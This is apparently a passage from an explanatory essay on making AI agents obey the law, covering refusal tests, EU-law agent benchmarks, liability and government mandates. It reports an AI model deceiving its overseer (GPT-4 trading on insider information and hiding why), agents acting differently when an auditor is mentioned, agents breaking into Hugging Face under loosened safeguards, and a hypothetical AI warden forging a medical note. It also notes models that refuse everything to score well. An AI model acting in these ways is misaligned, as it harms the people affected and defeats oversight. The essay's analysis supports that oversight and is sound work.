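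Developers also measure how often a model refuses forbidden requests. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 results for GPT-4.5, which correctly refused 85% to 99% of such requests, depending on the test, and complied with 71% to 85% of acceptable ones. The compliance rate matters because a model could get a perfect refusal score by refusing everything. But many forbidden requests are legal, and these tests cover what a user asks for, whereas in the vacancy example the user asked for nothing illegal and the agent found the shortcut itself.

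In an experiment published in 2024, Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 act as a stock trader in a simulation and gave it an inside tip about a merger. Although it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, it traded on the tip and then hid its reason from its manager, without being instructed to do either.

By 2025 researchers had begun building such tests around particular laws, including the EU's data-protection rules and its AI Act. Lichkovski and colleagues gave agents harmless-looking requests that they could carry out legally or illegally under EU law, then checked their actions against the legislation. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues say this research is still in its early stages and call for tests in more areas of law, comparisons with how often people comply, and studies of agents in real use.

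A good test would also check whether the agent's compliance depends on thinking it is being watched. Researchers could run the vacancy task 1,000 times and mention an auditor in half the runs. If the agent used the shortcut in 2% of the runs that mentioned an auditor and 10% of the others, its average rate of 6% would understate how often it uses the shortcut when no auditor is mentioned.

### Liability or a mandate?

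Some developers have already started on legal alignment without a new law. In February 2025, OpenAI's published rules for its models required them to comply with applicable laws. The following year, its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test for which the company had reduced their safeguards, so a written rule alone does not ensure that models obey the law.

Ordinary liability gives businesses a reason to want AI agents that obey the law. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues suggest that such agents could be worth more to buyers because they expose them to fewer lawsuits. This holds only if lawsuits are likely enough. In the vacancy example, where the firm could save $750 but risks losing $50,000, the law-following agent is the better choice once the chance of a lawsuit exceeds 1.5%. Record-keeping rules and active enforcement could raise the chance above that level without imposing any duty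 on how the agent is designed.

Liability is weakest where the user is a government. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prisoner who will lose some of his sight without daily medicine. To punish him, a warden forges a doctor's note stopping the treatment. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him under federal civil-rights law, and the state will probably pay. But if the warden is an AI agent, it is not a "person" he can sue. The medical staff were deceived, and the state may be immune, in which case nobody owes him compensation.

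Congress could close that gap by letting the prisoner sue the state, but money would not restore his sight. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that before governments give an agent official power, they verify that it will obey the law even when someone orders it not to. This new mandate would be a form of special treatment, though a narrow one, since governments already screen the people they hire for such posts. O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure when a mandate would be justified outside government.

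Verification would have the same weakness as any other test that an agent might recognise, so the prison could also set its pharmacy system to reject any prescription change until a doctor confirms it in person. That would protect the prisoner from both a dishonest agent and a dishonest human warden.
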